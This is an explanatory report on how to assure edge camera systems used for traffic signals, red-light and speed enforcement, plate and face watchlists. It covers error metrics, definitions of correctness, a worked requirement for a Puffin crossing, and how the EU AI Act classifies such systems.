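# Assuring edge vision systems in surveillance and traffic management: what the evidence must show

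## What edge vision systems are and what assurance means

An edge vision system is a camera with a computer in or near it that analyses the images on site, then triggers an action or sends an alert. "Edge" means the outer end of a network, where the data originate. Cities and police forces use these systems to count traffic, time traffic lights, catch drivers who run red lights, and look for wanted cars and people. The older arrangement, which many cities still use, sends video over a network to a control room, where staff watch it or servers process it.

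Much of the demand for these systems comes from a shortage of staff. Charran and Dubey (2026), in *Edge-AI Perception Node for Cooperative Road-Safety Enforcement and Connected-Vehicle Integration*, report more than 11 million recorded traffic violations in India in 2023 and roughly one traffic officer for every 4,000 vehicles. American communities ran 338 speed-camera programmes and 351 red-light programmes in 2025, according to Smart Cities Dive, but that count does not separate cameras that analyse their own pictures from simpler ones.

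When edge vision systems make errors, people can be fined, stopped by police or left waiting at a traffic light that never changes. Regulators, courts and the authorities that run the cameras therefore want grounds for relying on these systems. Engineers call these grounds assurance.

### One image through a roadside unit

Charran and Dubey's unit is a good example because it does almost all the processing, from image to offence record, on one small circuit board, an Nvidia Jetson Nano. In their live tests, the camera was about 12 feet up, as it would be at a junction.

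Each frame goes first to a detector, here a small neural network from the widely used YOLO family. The detector draws a box around everything it has learned to find (vehicles, number plates, lane markings, zebra crossings) and gives each box a label and a confidence score. The system discards boxes that score below 0.5. A single frame doesn't show what came before it, so a second program, the tracker, links the boxes from one frame to the next. It predicts where each vehicle should have moved, compares appearances, and gives the vehicle a number that stays with it, so that the system doesn't count one car waiting at the lights as thirty new cars every second.

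Then comes the decision rule, which in this unit is plain geometry. For red-light running, the software takes one edge of the zebra crossing as the stop line and records an offence when a tracked vehicle crosses it on red. For speeding it uses two lines across the road:

v = d / (N × T)

Here d is the distance between the lines, N is the number of frames the vehicle takes to travel between them, and T is the time per frame. With lines 100 metres apart and 30 frames a second, a car that takes 216 frames covers the distance in 7.2 seconds, which is 50 km/h. Miscounting by one frame would change that result by only about 0.2 km/h. The unit's average error was 3.2 km/h on recorded clips and between 6 and 9 km/h in the live tests, so most of the error must come from something else, perhaps bounding boxes that fit the vehicle loosely or frames that arrive late.

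Another program reads the number plate. It sharpens the contrast, turns the image into characters, rejects any string that does not fit the Indian plate format, and combines the readings from several frames by vote. The unit stores the time, the offence, the vehicle's tracking number and a scrambled form of the plate, and sends a short message to the traffic authority's server. The median time from frame to stored record was 35 milliseconds.

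An error at one stage of this chain affects the stages after it. The unit finds its own stop line at start-up in about three seconds, while engineers would otherwise spend 8 to 12 hours per site drawing such zones by hand. But if the detector misplaces the zebra crossing, the stop line is wrong for every car that follows.

Other units have a shorter chain or end it differently. The system in *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) triggers a warning light and a loudspeaker at the junction, with no official involved. *Data collection from highways* (2026) uses no trained model. Its software subtracts the unmoving background, treats what remains as moving objects, and counts them as they cross an imaginary line. This method needs little enough computing power to run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer popular with hobbyists, and it counted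 with 91% accuracy in a field deployment.

### Why the analysis runs at the roadside

Bengaluru has more than 5,000 safety cameras. Sharma, Naman and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Scaling Real-Time Traffic Analytics on Edge-Cloud Fabrics for City-Scale Camera Networks* that analysing all of them centrally would mean moving hundreds of gigabits of video and processing over 100,000 frames every second. In their design, roadside computers do the detection and tracking and forward only summaries of the traffic, every 5 to 30 seconds. This saves bandwidth and avoids the delay of a round trip to a distant server. Their testbed replayed recorded footage on 100 streams, which is evidence that the computers can keep up, but it did not test how well the system works in rain or with a dirty lens.

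Privacy is the other reason to process video on the device. If the video stays there, less of it can be stolen or misused elsewhere. Charran and Dubey's unit sends out license plates only in scrambled form, unless the law requires the originals.

Edge systems run on small computers, which limits how many cameras each one can handle. The two computers that Sharma and colleagues used process about 200 and 400 frames a second, enough for 8 and 16 cameras at 25 frames a second each. Covering the whole city would take more than 300 of the larger one. Power matters as much as speed. Charran and Dubey rejected a newer detector that was 2 to 3% more accurate, partly because it drew 15 to 20% more power and they had only 10 watts in total. The tracker in *Edge Assisted Multi-Camera Vehicle Tracking Framework for Real-Time and Scalable Deployment* (2025) takes only 3 to 6 milliseconds a frame, but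 it tracks vehicles' identities less reliably than more demanding software that doesn't have to run in real time. A computer on a street pole is also easy to reach physically. In *Trustworthy Edge AI*, Sen and Dasgupta (2026) list tampering, theft of cryptographic keys and malicious replacement software among the dangers, and point out that a small device often lacks the capacity for strong defences.

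### Four uses, and who pays for the errors

A false alert is an alert raised when the target is absent, and a miss is a failure to raise an alert when the target is present. The consequences of each depend on who or what acts on the system's output.

At a traffic signal, the "alert" is usually a request for a green light. A false alert gives green to an empty lane while everybody else waits. A miss leaves a driver or cyclist at a red that does not change, and some of them will eventually go through it. The consequences are mostly small and shared among road users. They are more serious when the system has to detect a pedestrian in the road or a broken-down car, because a miss can then lead to a death, whereas a false alert takes a minute of an operator's time and, if it happens often, makes the operator less attentive to the next alarm. A controller at a busy junction in San Anselmo, California,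 has tracked cars, bicycles, buses and pedestrians to run the lights since August 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's case note *San Anselmo using AI-controlled traffic lights at busy intersection* (2026).

In enforcement, by contrast, a false alert is worse than a miss. A false alert can lead to a fine for an innocent owner, who must then pay or spend time contesting it. A miss lets one offender off and slightly increases the risk to other road users. An authority that cares about fairness will accept many misses to avoid one wrong fine, and will have a person check the image before issuing a fine.

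Number-plate alerts use the same reading step as enforcement, but no offence has to take place in front of the camera. The software compares every passing plate with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles and alerts police to a match. One misread character can send officers after the wrong car. An out-of-date list can do the same even when the camera reads the plate correctly, and no test of the vision software will catch that error. Either error can harm the driver, who may be stopped by officers who think they are dealing with a car thief. If the system misses a wanted car, the harm falls on the victims of whatever its driver did or goes on to do, and usually nobody knows the system missed it.

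Face watchlist software turns each face into a string of numbers, measures how similar it is to the faces on a list, and raises an alert when the similarity is above a threshold. Unlike number plates, which either match or don't, faces resemble each other by degrees, so somebody has to choose the threshold. A lower threshold finds more of the people police are looking for, but also leads police to stop more passers-by who merely look like them.

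A passer-by whom police stop by mistake did not choose the threshold and cannot change it, while the authority that can change it suffers little from the mistake. This is a good reason to want evidence that outsiders can inspect.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a person marks 20 vehicles in a video. These marks are the ground truth, which scorers treat as correct. The system reports 18 vehicles. Sixteen match marked vehicles, one is a shadow, and one is a second box on a lorry it had already found. The system therefore has 16 hits, 2 false alerts and 4 misses.

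Recall is the share of real cases that the system detects, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of its alerts that are right, here 16 of 18, or 89%. Comparing only the totals, 18 alerts against 20 real cases, would make the count look 90% accurate and hide six errors, because the two false alerts partly offset the four misses. Counting accuracy can be good enough for planning a road but would be of little use in court.

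Whether a system's box matches the true box depends on their intersection over union, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the system's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right, they share 4,000 pixels and cover 6,000 in total, so their intersection over union is 0.67. That counts as a match at a threshold of 0.5, which Charran and Dubey use to score their detector, but not at 0.75. The same system can therefore have quite different recall on the same video depending on the threshold.

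A single score has to weigh the two kinds of error against each other. For systems that predict collisions at junctions, U.S. DOT (2026) uses the F2 score, on the ground that a missed conflict is a greater safety risk than a false one. Written in counts, with H for hits, M for misses and F for false alerts, it is

F2 = 5H / (5H + 4M + F)

so one miss weighs as much as four false alerts. The system above scores 0.82. One that found 18 of the 20 vehicles at the price of four false alerts would score 0.88, although its precision is lower. For a junction warning that seems the right order; for fines it would be the wrong one.

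The results of Charran and Dubey's live test depend heavily on what is counted. In three clips totalling 17 minutes and showing 225 vehicles, the unit found 18 of 19 offences, a recall of 94.7%, and raised no false alerts. The paper's headline accuracy is 97.7%. The plate figures also differ: the text reports 79 of 93 plates read correctly, or 84.9%, while the table of live results reports 15 of 19. The plate totals in that table match the offence totals for each clip, so they are probably the offenders' plates. If so, a fine could have reached the right owner in at most 15 of 19 cases, or 79%, which is the figure a police force would most want to know. Seventeen minutes is also far too short a test to estimate how many false alerts the unit would raise in a year.

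Recall also depends on the setting in which it is measured. The bicycle and pedestrian unit uses a fisheye lens, and its developers tested two detectors on fisheye-style images. The detector they had trained for the lens found 77% of all objects, while the original found 40%. Even the better detector missed about a quarter of the people, although each pedestrian appears in many frames, which gives the unit more chances to detect them. The gap between the two detectors comes from the training and would not show in a test on ordinary photographs.

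### Assurance, testing, certification and trust

All these figures are evidence, and assurance is the confidence they are supposed to justify. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current international vocabulary, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". For an edge vision system, this means justified confidence that the system meets stated requirements in its intended setting, with the justification open to outside inspection.

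The standard requires a claim to be a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property, with limits on the property's value and uncertainty, and with the conditions and period for which the claim holds. "This unit is 97.7% accurate" does not meet these requirements. "This unit will record at least 90% of red-light offences at this junction, in daylight and dry weather, for the next twelve months" comes much closer, and someone could show it to be false. An assurance case is the document that connects such a claim to its evidence through an argument.

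Testing provides evidence for a claim. Assurance also requires an argument that the test conditions resemble those on the street, and this argument is often the weak part.

Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or process meets specified requirements. According to the conformity-assessment standard ISO/IEC 17000, as reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, such a statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. A certificate also covers only the specified requirements, so if they leave out night-time, a certified system can still fail at night.

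Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assured Autonomy* that people will mistrust or over-trust a system whose workings they cannot see. An independent roadmap on the UK government's site uses the term "justified trust", and assurance is meant to provide the justification. The developer, the operator or an outside firm can carry out assurance. An outside firm is more independent, but the UK government acknowledges in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) that the quality of such firms' services is currently unclear and that audited companies may not want to share the information auditors need.

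### "Assured autonomy"

Research on these questions for learning systems grew largely out of American military funding. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, opened its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017, as Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017) reported. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, existing methods assumed that a system stops learning once it is in service. To address this, the programme proposed "continual assurance", in which engineers establish safety and correctness provisionally at design time, then monitor and update that judgement as the system and its surroundings change.

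The same difficulty has since arisen with street cameras. In the Bengaluru design, the roadside computers label their own images with the help of a larger model and retrain their detectors on them, so the detector running next month may not be one that anyone has tested.

The first phase of the programme ended with trials on an aircraft, a ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes how the safety software detected that something had obscured the taxiing aircraft's camera feed and stopped the aircraft. The programme's manager said important work remained before any of the technology could go into real use. Stopping is a safe response for an aircraft on the ground, but a traffic signal has no equally simple option because the cars are still there when it stops working.

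Topcu and colleagues reported on three workshops held in 2019 and 2020, and included smart cities among their examples. They concluded that assurance is "context-dependent and not once and for all", meaning that an assurance argument holds only for the environment, assumptions and threats it was made for. They expected that engineers could prove things about a system's control software, but that any verification of a neural network that interprets images would have to be statistical. They proposed replacing "design, verify, and deploy" with provisional verification and continued checks of the assumptions.

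Edge cameras first appeared by name in this literature in *Adversarially Robust Edge-Based Object Detection for Assuredly Autonomous Systems* (2022), a paper for the IEEE's conference on assured autonomy. It states that vision systems for surveillance and traffic management "must be assuredly correct and performant", and its title links correctness to resistance against deliberate attack. Three researchers on an army-funded project made the same link in Purdue University's *Assured autonomy* (2023), where they put the defence of machine learning against manipulation first among the field's foundations. They also wrote that assured autonomy had no commonly accepted definition yet.

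The 2025 ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary does not quite fill that gap, because it expressly leaves out the assurance of services in continuing operation. A camera used to fine drivers every day for ten years is such a service. Over that time the lens gets dirty, the council repaints the junction and the supplier updates the model, and after each change somebody has to check whether the old evidence still applies.

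## What it means for such a system to be correct

Programmers usually call a program correct when it meets its specification for every permitted input. The specification for a program that sorts numbers fits in one sentence: the output contains the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. Anyone can check whether an output meets that specification, and for a short program a mathematician can prove that the output will meet it for every permitted input.

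A colour image from an ordinary high-definition camera is a list of about six million numbers, and nobody can write a rule that separates the lists that show a pedestrian from those that don't. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that a rule might define a pedestrian as a thing with legs, arms, a torso and a head, but "leg" would then need a definition in terms of pixels, which is no easier to write. Engineers therefore use machine learning for this job.

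"Pedestrian" is hard to define even in words. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which, read literally, excludes anyone in a wheelchair. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person", which the paper considers, would include the drivers of passing cars. VicRoads, the road authority of the Australian state of Victoria, gave a physical definition in its *Specification for Puffin Crossing "Walk" Detectors* (2004). It defines a pedestrian as at least 1 metre tall, half a metre wide and 20 kilograms in weight, and moving like a walking five-year-old. It also counts people in wheelchairs and pushchairs. A tester can use this definition by sending a child of the right size over the crossing, but it doesn't help anyone judge a picture, because pictures don't show weight.

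Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes the problem using a trained model f and the true function g, which gives the right answer for every image. The model is correct if f(x) = g(x) for every image x in its intended range. But g is usually unknown, so anyone who calls a vision system correct has to mean something else. They could reasonably mean one of four things: the system agrees with human labels, it does as well as people would with the same poor images, it stays within an error rate under stated conditions, or the larger system it belongs to produces the right outcome.

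### Agreement with human labels

People mark what they see in a set of images, and the system is correct to the extent that its output matches their marks. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for automated driving, formalizes this by defining the task as a function that gives the ground truth and the software as another function meant to approximate it. This approach is very useful because it produces numbers, and every recall and precision figure in the previous section depends on it.

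The labels then take the place of the missing specification. The white paper on certified systems accepts this and concludes that the dataset must meet the standards of a specification, including completeness. This is demanding, because a dataset with no pictures of wheelchair users at night specifies nothing about them, and a system could agree with every label and still miss them all. Labellers also have to settle questions that nobody anticipated, such as whether someone on a bench beside the crossing is waiting to cross.

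Scoring against labels also treats all errors as equal, even though their consequences differ. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) argues that perception software should detect "all and only the elements that impact control decisions". Plain recall gives the same weight to a person at the kerb, who affects the traffic signal, as to a person looking in a shop window, who doesn't. A supplier could therefore improve recall by detecting more people who don't affect the signal.

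### Doing as well as people

Another approach is to judge the system against what people can see in the same image. If people can recognise a car through frost on the lens, the system should too, but it isn't required to if nobody can. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measured how degraded an image can be before people stop recognising what it shows, and used the results to write requirements that a computer can check.

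They took photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and applied eight kinds of change, among them frost, blur, noise, brightness and heavy compression. To compare different kinds of damage they needed one scale, so they used

Δv = 1 − VIF

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 for a perfect copy. Changes that people can't see, or that improve the picture, score 0.

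About 2,000 online participants saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and answered "car" or "not car". Each kind of change had 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one, which gave 80,000 answers. The researchers sorted the answers by Δv and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. For frost, accuracy held up to a Δv of 0.84, and people's answers stayed consistent with those for the originals up to 0.91.

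Each limit became a requirement. With frost up to 0.84, a model's accuracy must be no lower than on clean pictures. With frost up to 0.91, the model must keep its original answer as often as it does when pictures are barely changed. Checking the second requirement needs no labels, so an operator could do it with footage from its own cameras.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements at 95% confidence, but the shortfall varied widely. Under frost, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, fell from 99.6% to 99.1%, while that of a standard model for another collection, the small, blurry pictures of CIFAR-10, fell from 99.6% to 95.7%. One model ranked second of seven for maintaining its accuracy under compression but last for giving the same answers as before compression.

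The comparison is stricter for the models than for people, though. The researchers set the limits where human accuracy had demonstrably fallen, but a model passed only if its accuracy had demonstrably not fallen, so uncertainty favored people and counted against the models. ResNet50 failed under noise even though its estimated loss, 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61, is compatible with no loss. A model with exactly zero loss would usually fail too. This burden of proof may be right for a safety device, but the result doesn't mean that people outperformed all 13 models.

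The accuracy requirement is also relative to the model's accuracy on clean pictures. In one of the study's worked examples, a model that is right on only a third of the clean pictures passes because it is right on a third of the altered ones too. A buyer would need a separate minimum accuracy for clean pictures.

The study covers much less than a street camera has to do. It tested only whether a picture contained a car, not where the car was, and it did not test pedestrians, plates or faces. It used still pictures and left out hazards that involve time. It also applied one change at a time, whereas a wet night brings glare, blur and low contrast together. The limits don't carry over to other kinds of picture, since the frost limit was 0.61 for CIFAR-10 instead of 0.84. A highway authority would therefore have to repeat the experiment with its own images. This would be fairly quick, since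 Hu and colleagues put the viewing time at 1,000 seconds for each kind of change, against some 600,000 seconds to label a typical training set.

Human performance is also the wrong standard for some tasks. Nobody can tell 50 km/h from 53 by eye, so a speed camera has to be far more accurate than people. A pedestrian the camera misses is in the same danger whether or not a person would also have missed them.

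### An error rate within an operating domain

An operating domain is the set of places, weather, light, traffic and camera positions for which someone claims that the system works. On this view the system is correct if it makes no more than a stated share of errors within that domain. Pai defines the probability of failure as

P(failure) = the sum of P(x) over every image x that the model gets wrong

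where P(x) is the probability that the camera meets image x. The error rate therefore depends on the street as well as on the model. Move the same camera to a town with more snow, or more cyclists, and the rate changes.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) gives an example requirement that a car's software must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away, in their correct position, under every condition on an attached list. Testers can then test the conditions one at a time. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, want the specification to cover lighting, clothing, crowding and how much of a person is hidden, and to set a detection range and limits on uncertainty and timing for each driving scenario.

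A requirement like this is useful because evidence can show that a system fails to meet it, but an average doesn't show whom the errors affect. As Pai points out, a model that has stopped learning gives the same answer to the same image every time. A miss rate of one in a thousand may therefore mean that everybody runs a small risk, or that the camera misses the same man in an unusual wheelchair every morning.

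The edges of the domain also cause problems. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed 104 papers on software-controlled machines. A guarantee about a model of such a machine holds for the real one only if the assumptions behind it hold, and the survey found that papers often leave their assumptions about sensing and perception vague. Performance may also drop sharply outside the domain. One engineer in the interview study *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) warned that when things are slightly off, the result can be "complete degradation of the entire system".

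### The right outcome for the whole system

A signal controller's decision depends only on whether anyone is waiting. If the vision software counts three people when there are two, the count doesn't match the label, but the lights still behave correctly. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) formalizes this idea as a perception contract. For each true state of the world, the contract lists the outputs that the vision software may give, and engineers check that the control loop stays safe for all of them. At a crossing, the contract for "two people waiting" could permit any count except zero. Engineers can write this contract without defining a pedestrian in pixels, but they still need labelled images to check whether the software satisfies it.

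Pai derives a model's requirements from the failure rate allowed for the whole system, using the example of a camera that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The safety assessment allows the warning to be lost at a rate of one in 1,000 flight hours. Of this, the analysis allots 4 in 10,000 flights to missed signs, then halves the figure, partly because an average flight passes two signs. From the resulting limit, Pai calculates how many of 12 successive images must contain a detection before the system confirms a sign, and how often the model may miss the sign in a single image. Deriving a target this way gives a reason for it, which a round number such as 95% recall usually lacks.

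Testing the parts separately cannot replace testing the whole system. In the example system of *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a pedestrian detector feeds a braking controller with fixed rules. Even if the controller follows its rules perfectly, the car can hit someone the detector missed in poor light. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, warn that passing tests of individual components can create false confidence in the whole system.

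Outcomes also have weaknesses as evidence, because a good outcome can be due to luck. If the camera misses a child but detects the adult beside her, the request for a green light stays active, but it might not if the child comes alone the next day. Suppliers also object, with some justification, that they don't control the signal controller, the police database or the officer who acts on an alert. The practitioners in the interview study found it difficult to specify requirements even for a whole perception system, let alone for everything connected to it.

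### Three hard cases

A camera may read a number plate correctly but match it to an out-of-date list of stolen vehicles and raise an alert. The reading agrees with the label, and any person would have read the plate the same way. Whether the alert counts as an error depends on whether the requirement covers plate readings or justified alerts. The outcome is plainly wrong either way, so a requirement for the camera must be paired with one that sets a maximum age for the list.

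If a parked van hides a pedestrian at the kerb and the camera reports nobody, whether that output is correct depends on the standard used. It is correct against labels made from that image alone, but a miss against labels made by someone who has watched the whole video. By the human standard, it is not an error. The supplier can also exclude hidden people from the domain, which lowers the error rate without making the pedestrian any safer. Judged by outcome, the crossing has failed, and a better model would not have helped. The remedy is a second camera, a push button or a ban on parking there.

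The last case is a detection that is right but too late. Pai's aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres a second and has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. It travels 46 metres in the 3 seconds the pilot takes to react and another 20 while braking, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the software. If the software takes two seconds to confirm the sign, its output matches the labels, but the aircraft is already in the wrong place. A requirement can also miss this problem. One example in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) requires an aircraft's sensors to "eventually" detect the correct runway exit with probability above 0.99, but sets no deadline.

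In all three cases only the outcome shows that something has gone wrong, so the outcome should determine what a requirement demands. The requirement is best written as an error rate within a domain, because testers can check it. Labels are then a means of scoring, and experiments like that of Hu and colleagues can help decide how much frost or blur the domain should include.

### A worked requirement for a crossing

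After a pedestrian presses the button at a British Puffin crossing, a detector checks that someone is still waiting. If no one is, the controller cancels the request and the traffic keeps moving, as Manston explains in *The challenges of using radar for pedestrian detection*. The older Pelican crossing would have stopped the traffic anyway. But if the Puffin's detector misses someone who is still waiting, the controller can cancel that person's request.

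Transport for London's *Kerbside Pedestrian Detector Requirement Specification* (2015) divides the pavement into areas where the detector must, may and must not detect people. It requires the detector to register a person within half a second of their entering the waiting area, work in light as low as 10 lux, ignore shadows, and change its output within 3 seconds of a fault. But it sets no limit on misses or false alerts. Since no real detector is perfect, a tester can't tell from the document how many errors a detector can make and still pass.

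The requirement below fills that gap. Its right-hand column covers the case where the same camera is also used to fine drivers who run the red light. The error limits and confidence levels are illustrative.

| | People waiting to cross | Drivers who run the red light |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | One named crossing with a waiting area of 4 by 2 metres; day and night, dry or rain, at 10 lux or more; people on foot, in wheelchairs or pushchairs, or with bicycles | The same crossing, only while the camera has a clear view of the plate, the stop line and the signal |
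| Event unit | One wait, from entering the area to the green signal | One vehicle crossing the stop line |
| Allowed misses | 1 wait in 1,000; separately, 1 in 200 at night, in rain, for children and for wheelchair users | 1 offence in 5 |
| Allowed false alerts | 1 in 20 abandoned requests still stops the traffic | 1 wrong fine per million lawful crossings |
| Delay | Detection within 0.5 seconds, held until the person leaves | Signal changes registered within 30 milliseconds; the record may arrive days later |
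| Confidence level | 95% for each limit | 95% for each limit |
| Safe fallback | Within 3 seconds of a fault, or of conditions leaving the domain, the controller keeps every request | The camera issues no fines |

A miss is any wait in which the camera takes longer than half a second to detect the person, or loses them so that the controller cancels the request. Misses are counted per wait because accuracy per image can be misleading. A 20-second wait produces 500 images at 25 frames a second. A system that is right on 99.9% of images may lose each person for an instant, which does no harm, or it may fail to detect one person in a thousand for the entire wait. The separate limits for children, wheelchair users and bad conditions prevent a good average from hiding poor detection in any of these cases. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the main limit takes about 3,000 waits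 without a miss.

When the camera fails, the crossing reverts to working like a Pelican, so drivers sometimes stop when nobody is waiting to cross, but no pedestrian loses a request. VicRoads similarly requires its detectors to signal "pedestrian present" when they lose power. NZTA, New Zealand's transport agency, recommends backing up intelligent detection with a push button, which would also help the person behind the van.

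For fines, the limit on false alerts has to be far stricter. If 10,000 vehicles a day cross the line lawfully, an error rate of one in a thousand would result in ten wrong fines a day. A rate of one in a million would result in one about every 100 days. The limit on misses can be loose, since a wrong fine is worse than a missed offence.

British rules for enforcement cameras also treat a wrong reading as worse than a missing one. Under the Home Office's *Speedmeter, traffic light and prohibited lane enforcement camera handbook* (2022), a device fails its test if it shows a reading outside the tolerance, but a blank screen is acceptable. At ordinary speeds, it may overstate a vehicle's speed by at most 2 mph and understate it by up to 5 mph. An automatic speed camera needs a second, independent measurement, the system must reject the offence if the two differ by more than 10%, and a person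 must verify each record. These checks matter because testing alone would take so long. To show with 95% confidence that the camera wrongly fines no more than one in a million lawful crossings, it would need to record about three million of them without an error, or 300 days of traffic at this site. For cameras that enforce closed motorway lanes, the Home Office asks for at least 500 test passages, half of them with the closure sign off, which is enough to expose a common fault but not a rare one.

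The acceptable delay also depends on the task. Under the handbook, a traffic-light camera should respond to a change of signal within 30 milliseconds, so that it doesn't record a driver who sets off on green. The evidence can take up to 14 days to reach secure storage at the police office.

The two uses also need opposite fallbacks. If dirt covers the lens, the controller should act as though somebody is always waiting, and the enforcement software should act as though nobody has committed an offence.

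## What laws, approvals and buyers ask to see

No law sets the error limits in the requirement above. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring them. From December 2027, the supplier of a "high-risk" system will have to choose metrics and thresholds in advance and show that the system meets them. But two cameras with identical software can be classified differently, depending on what they are for and who runs them.

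### Which of the four uses are high-risk

The Act lists most high-risk uses in its Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads that list. Classification depends on the purpose the supplier intends, so a supplier can't avoid a high-risk classification just by having a person check each alert.

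Face watchlists are the clearest case. Annex III includes remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance without their active involvement. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, also lists real-time police use in public places among the Act's nine prohibited practices. The Act makes exceptions for finding missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life and locating suspects in certain serious crimes. These exceptions need a national law and normally prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Systems that police use under an exception are high-risk, as are those that search recorded video.

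Number-plate alerts identify vehicles, so they are not biometric. Annex III also has a law-enforcement heading, but it lists only five uses, including evaluating the reliability of evidence and profiling people to detect crime. Comparing plates with a list of stolen cars seems to be neither. Software that picks out drivers as suspects because of where they travel profiles them and would be high-risk.

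For traffic signals, the relevant entry covers safety components in the management of road traffic. The draft includes software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, but excludes software that only analyses the flow. It also limits the entry to road authorities and operators that their government has identified as critical under a 2022 EU directive. A signal camera in a capital could therefore be high-risk while the same model in a small town is not. Suppliers may not know whether a customer is critical, because an authority need not disclose its status. The Commission says that suppliers may build to the high-risk rules anyway, and that buyers may require this in a contract without giving the reason.

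Under the draft, anyone classifying a system should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. A camera is therefore more likely to count as a safety component if it alone controls whether a pedestrian gets a green light than if a push button backs it up.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. It defines one as a component intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or one whose failure endangers people or property. The preamble excludes systems meant solely for efficiency or convenience. A supplier might therefore describe its signal camera as a way to shorten queues, but the second part of the definition should still cover the camera if its failure puts pedestrians in danger.

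### A camera that only issues fines

The Commission's draft does not list a camera that only issues fines among its included or excluded road-traffic examples, but its reasoning suggests that such a camera is not a safety component. A safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, whereas a fine arrives days after the offence and works by making drivers more careful. The draft also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage by third parties, and speeding drivers can reasonably be considered third parties.

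Speed cameras differ from the draft's positive examples, such as signal control or software that spots overweight loads on weak bridges, because the road goes on working even if a camera is out of order for a month. Still, they could arguably meet the new definition, which is about preventing risks to health and safety, because authorities install them to prevent deaths.

The law-enforcement heading fits no better. The draft excludes administrative offences, and many European countries classify minor traffic offences as administrative. The national classification isn't decisive, because courts also consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. The draft cites the EU Court of Justice's 2013 *Baláž* judgment, which concerned a traffic fine. Even if a speeding fine counts as criminal, the camera would still have to do one of the five listed things to fall under this heading.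 It produces evidence but doesn't evaluate the reliability of evidence, and it doesn't profile anyone.

So a camera used only to issue fines is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so this reading could change. The classification would also change if the same installation controlled the traffic lights. If the current reading holds, national approval of the devices, rather than the Act's accuracy rules, will have to protect drivers from wrong fines.

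### What the supplier of a high-risk system must show

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain the main technical requirements. Article 9, on risk management, requires the supplier to identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, reduce them, and repeat this for as long as the system is in use. The supplier must also test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. For the crossing in the previous section, good evidence would be a list of hazards, a limit such as one missed wait in 1,000, the reason for choosing that limit, and test results that meet it.

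The images used for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place where the system will work, so images of dry Californian streets would not be enough for a junction in Finland. A supplier can provide evidence of this with records of where, when and in what weather it collected the images, how many show wheelchair users, and how labellers settled disagreements.

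The system must log events automatically throughout its life. For face recognition at a distance, the log must include the start and end of each use, the list searched, the images that led to a match and the people who verified it. An inspector can check the log by trying to trace a few alerts back to their images and reviewers.

The rules on human oversight require a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. They also cover people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Nobody may act on a face match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can exempt police where this rule would be disproportionate. A staffing plan that names two reviewers is weak evidence of oversight. A better test would be to give reviewers a known mix of right and wrong matches and count how many wrong ones they reject.

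Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It sets no minimum figures, but the supplier must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Robustness covers faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, so it includes rain and a dirty lens. Cybersecurity covers deliberate manipulation, and the Act names poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. If a system keeps learning in service, its supplier must also address feedback loops, in which the model's mistakes become its training data. This would apply to the Bengaluru design, in which roadside computers label images for their own retraining.

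Who checks the evidence depends on how the system is used. The supplier of a signal camera assesses its own product and keeps a technical file for the authorities. The supplier of a face-recognition system may do the same only if it has fully applied official standards. Where those standards do not exist, an outside assessor must examine the supplier's quality system and technical file. For police systems, that assessor is a public authority.

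After the sale, the supplier has to collect and analyse performance data under a written plan and report serious incidents. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a template for this plan and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A plan that relied on complaints would find wrong fines but few misses, because a pedestrian who waits too long at a crossing seldom knows that a camera failed to detect them. Someone has to watch a sample of the video and count the misses.

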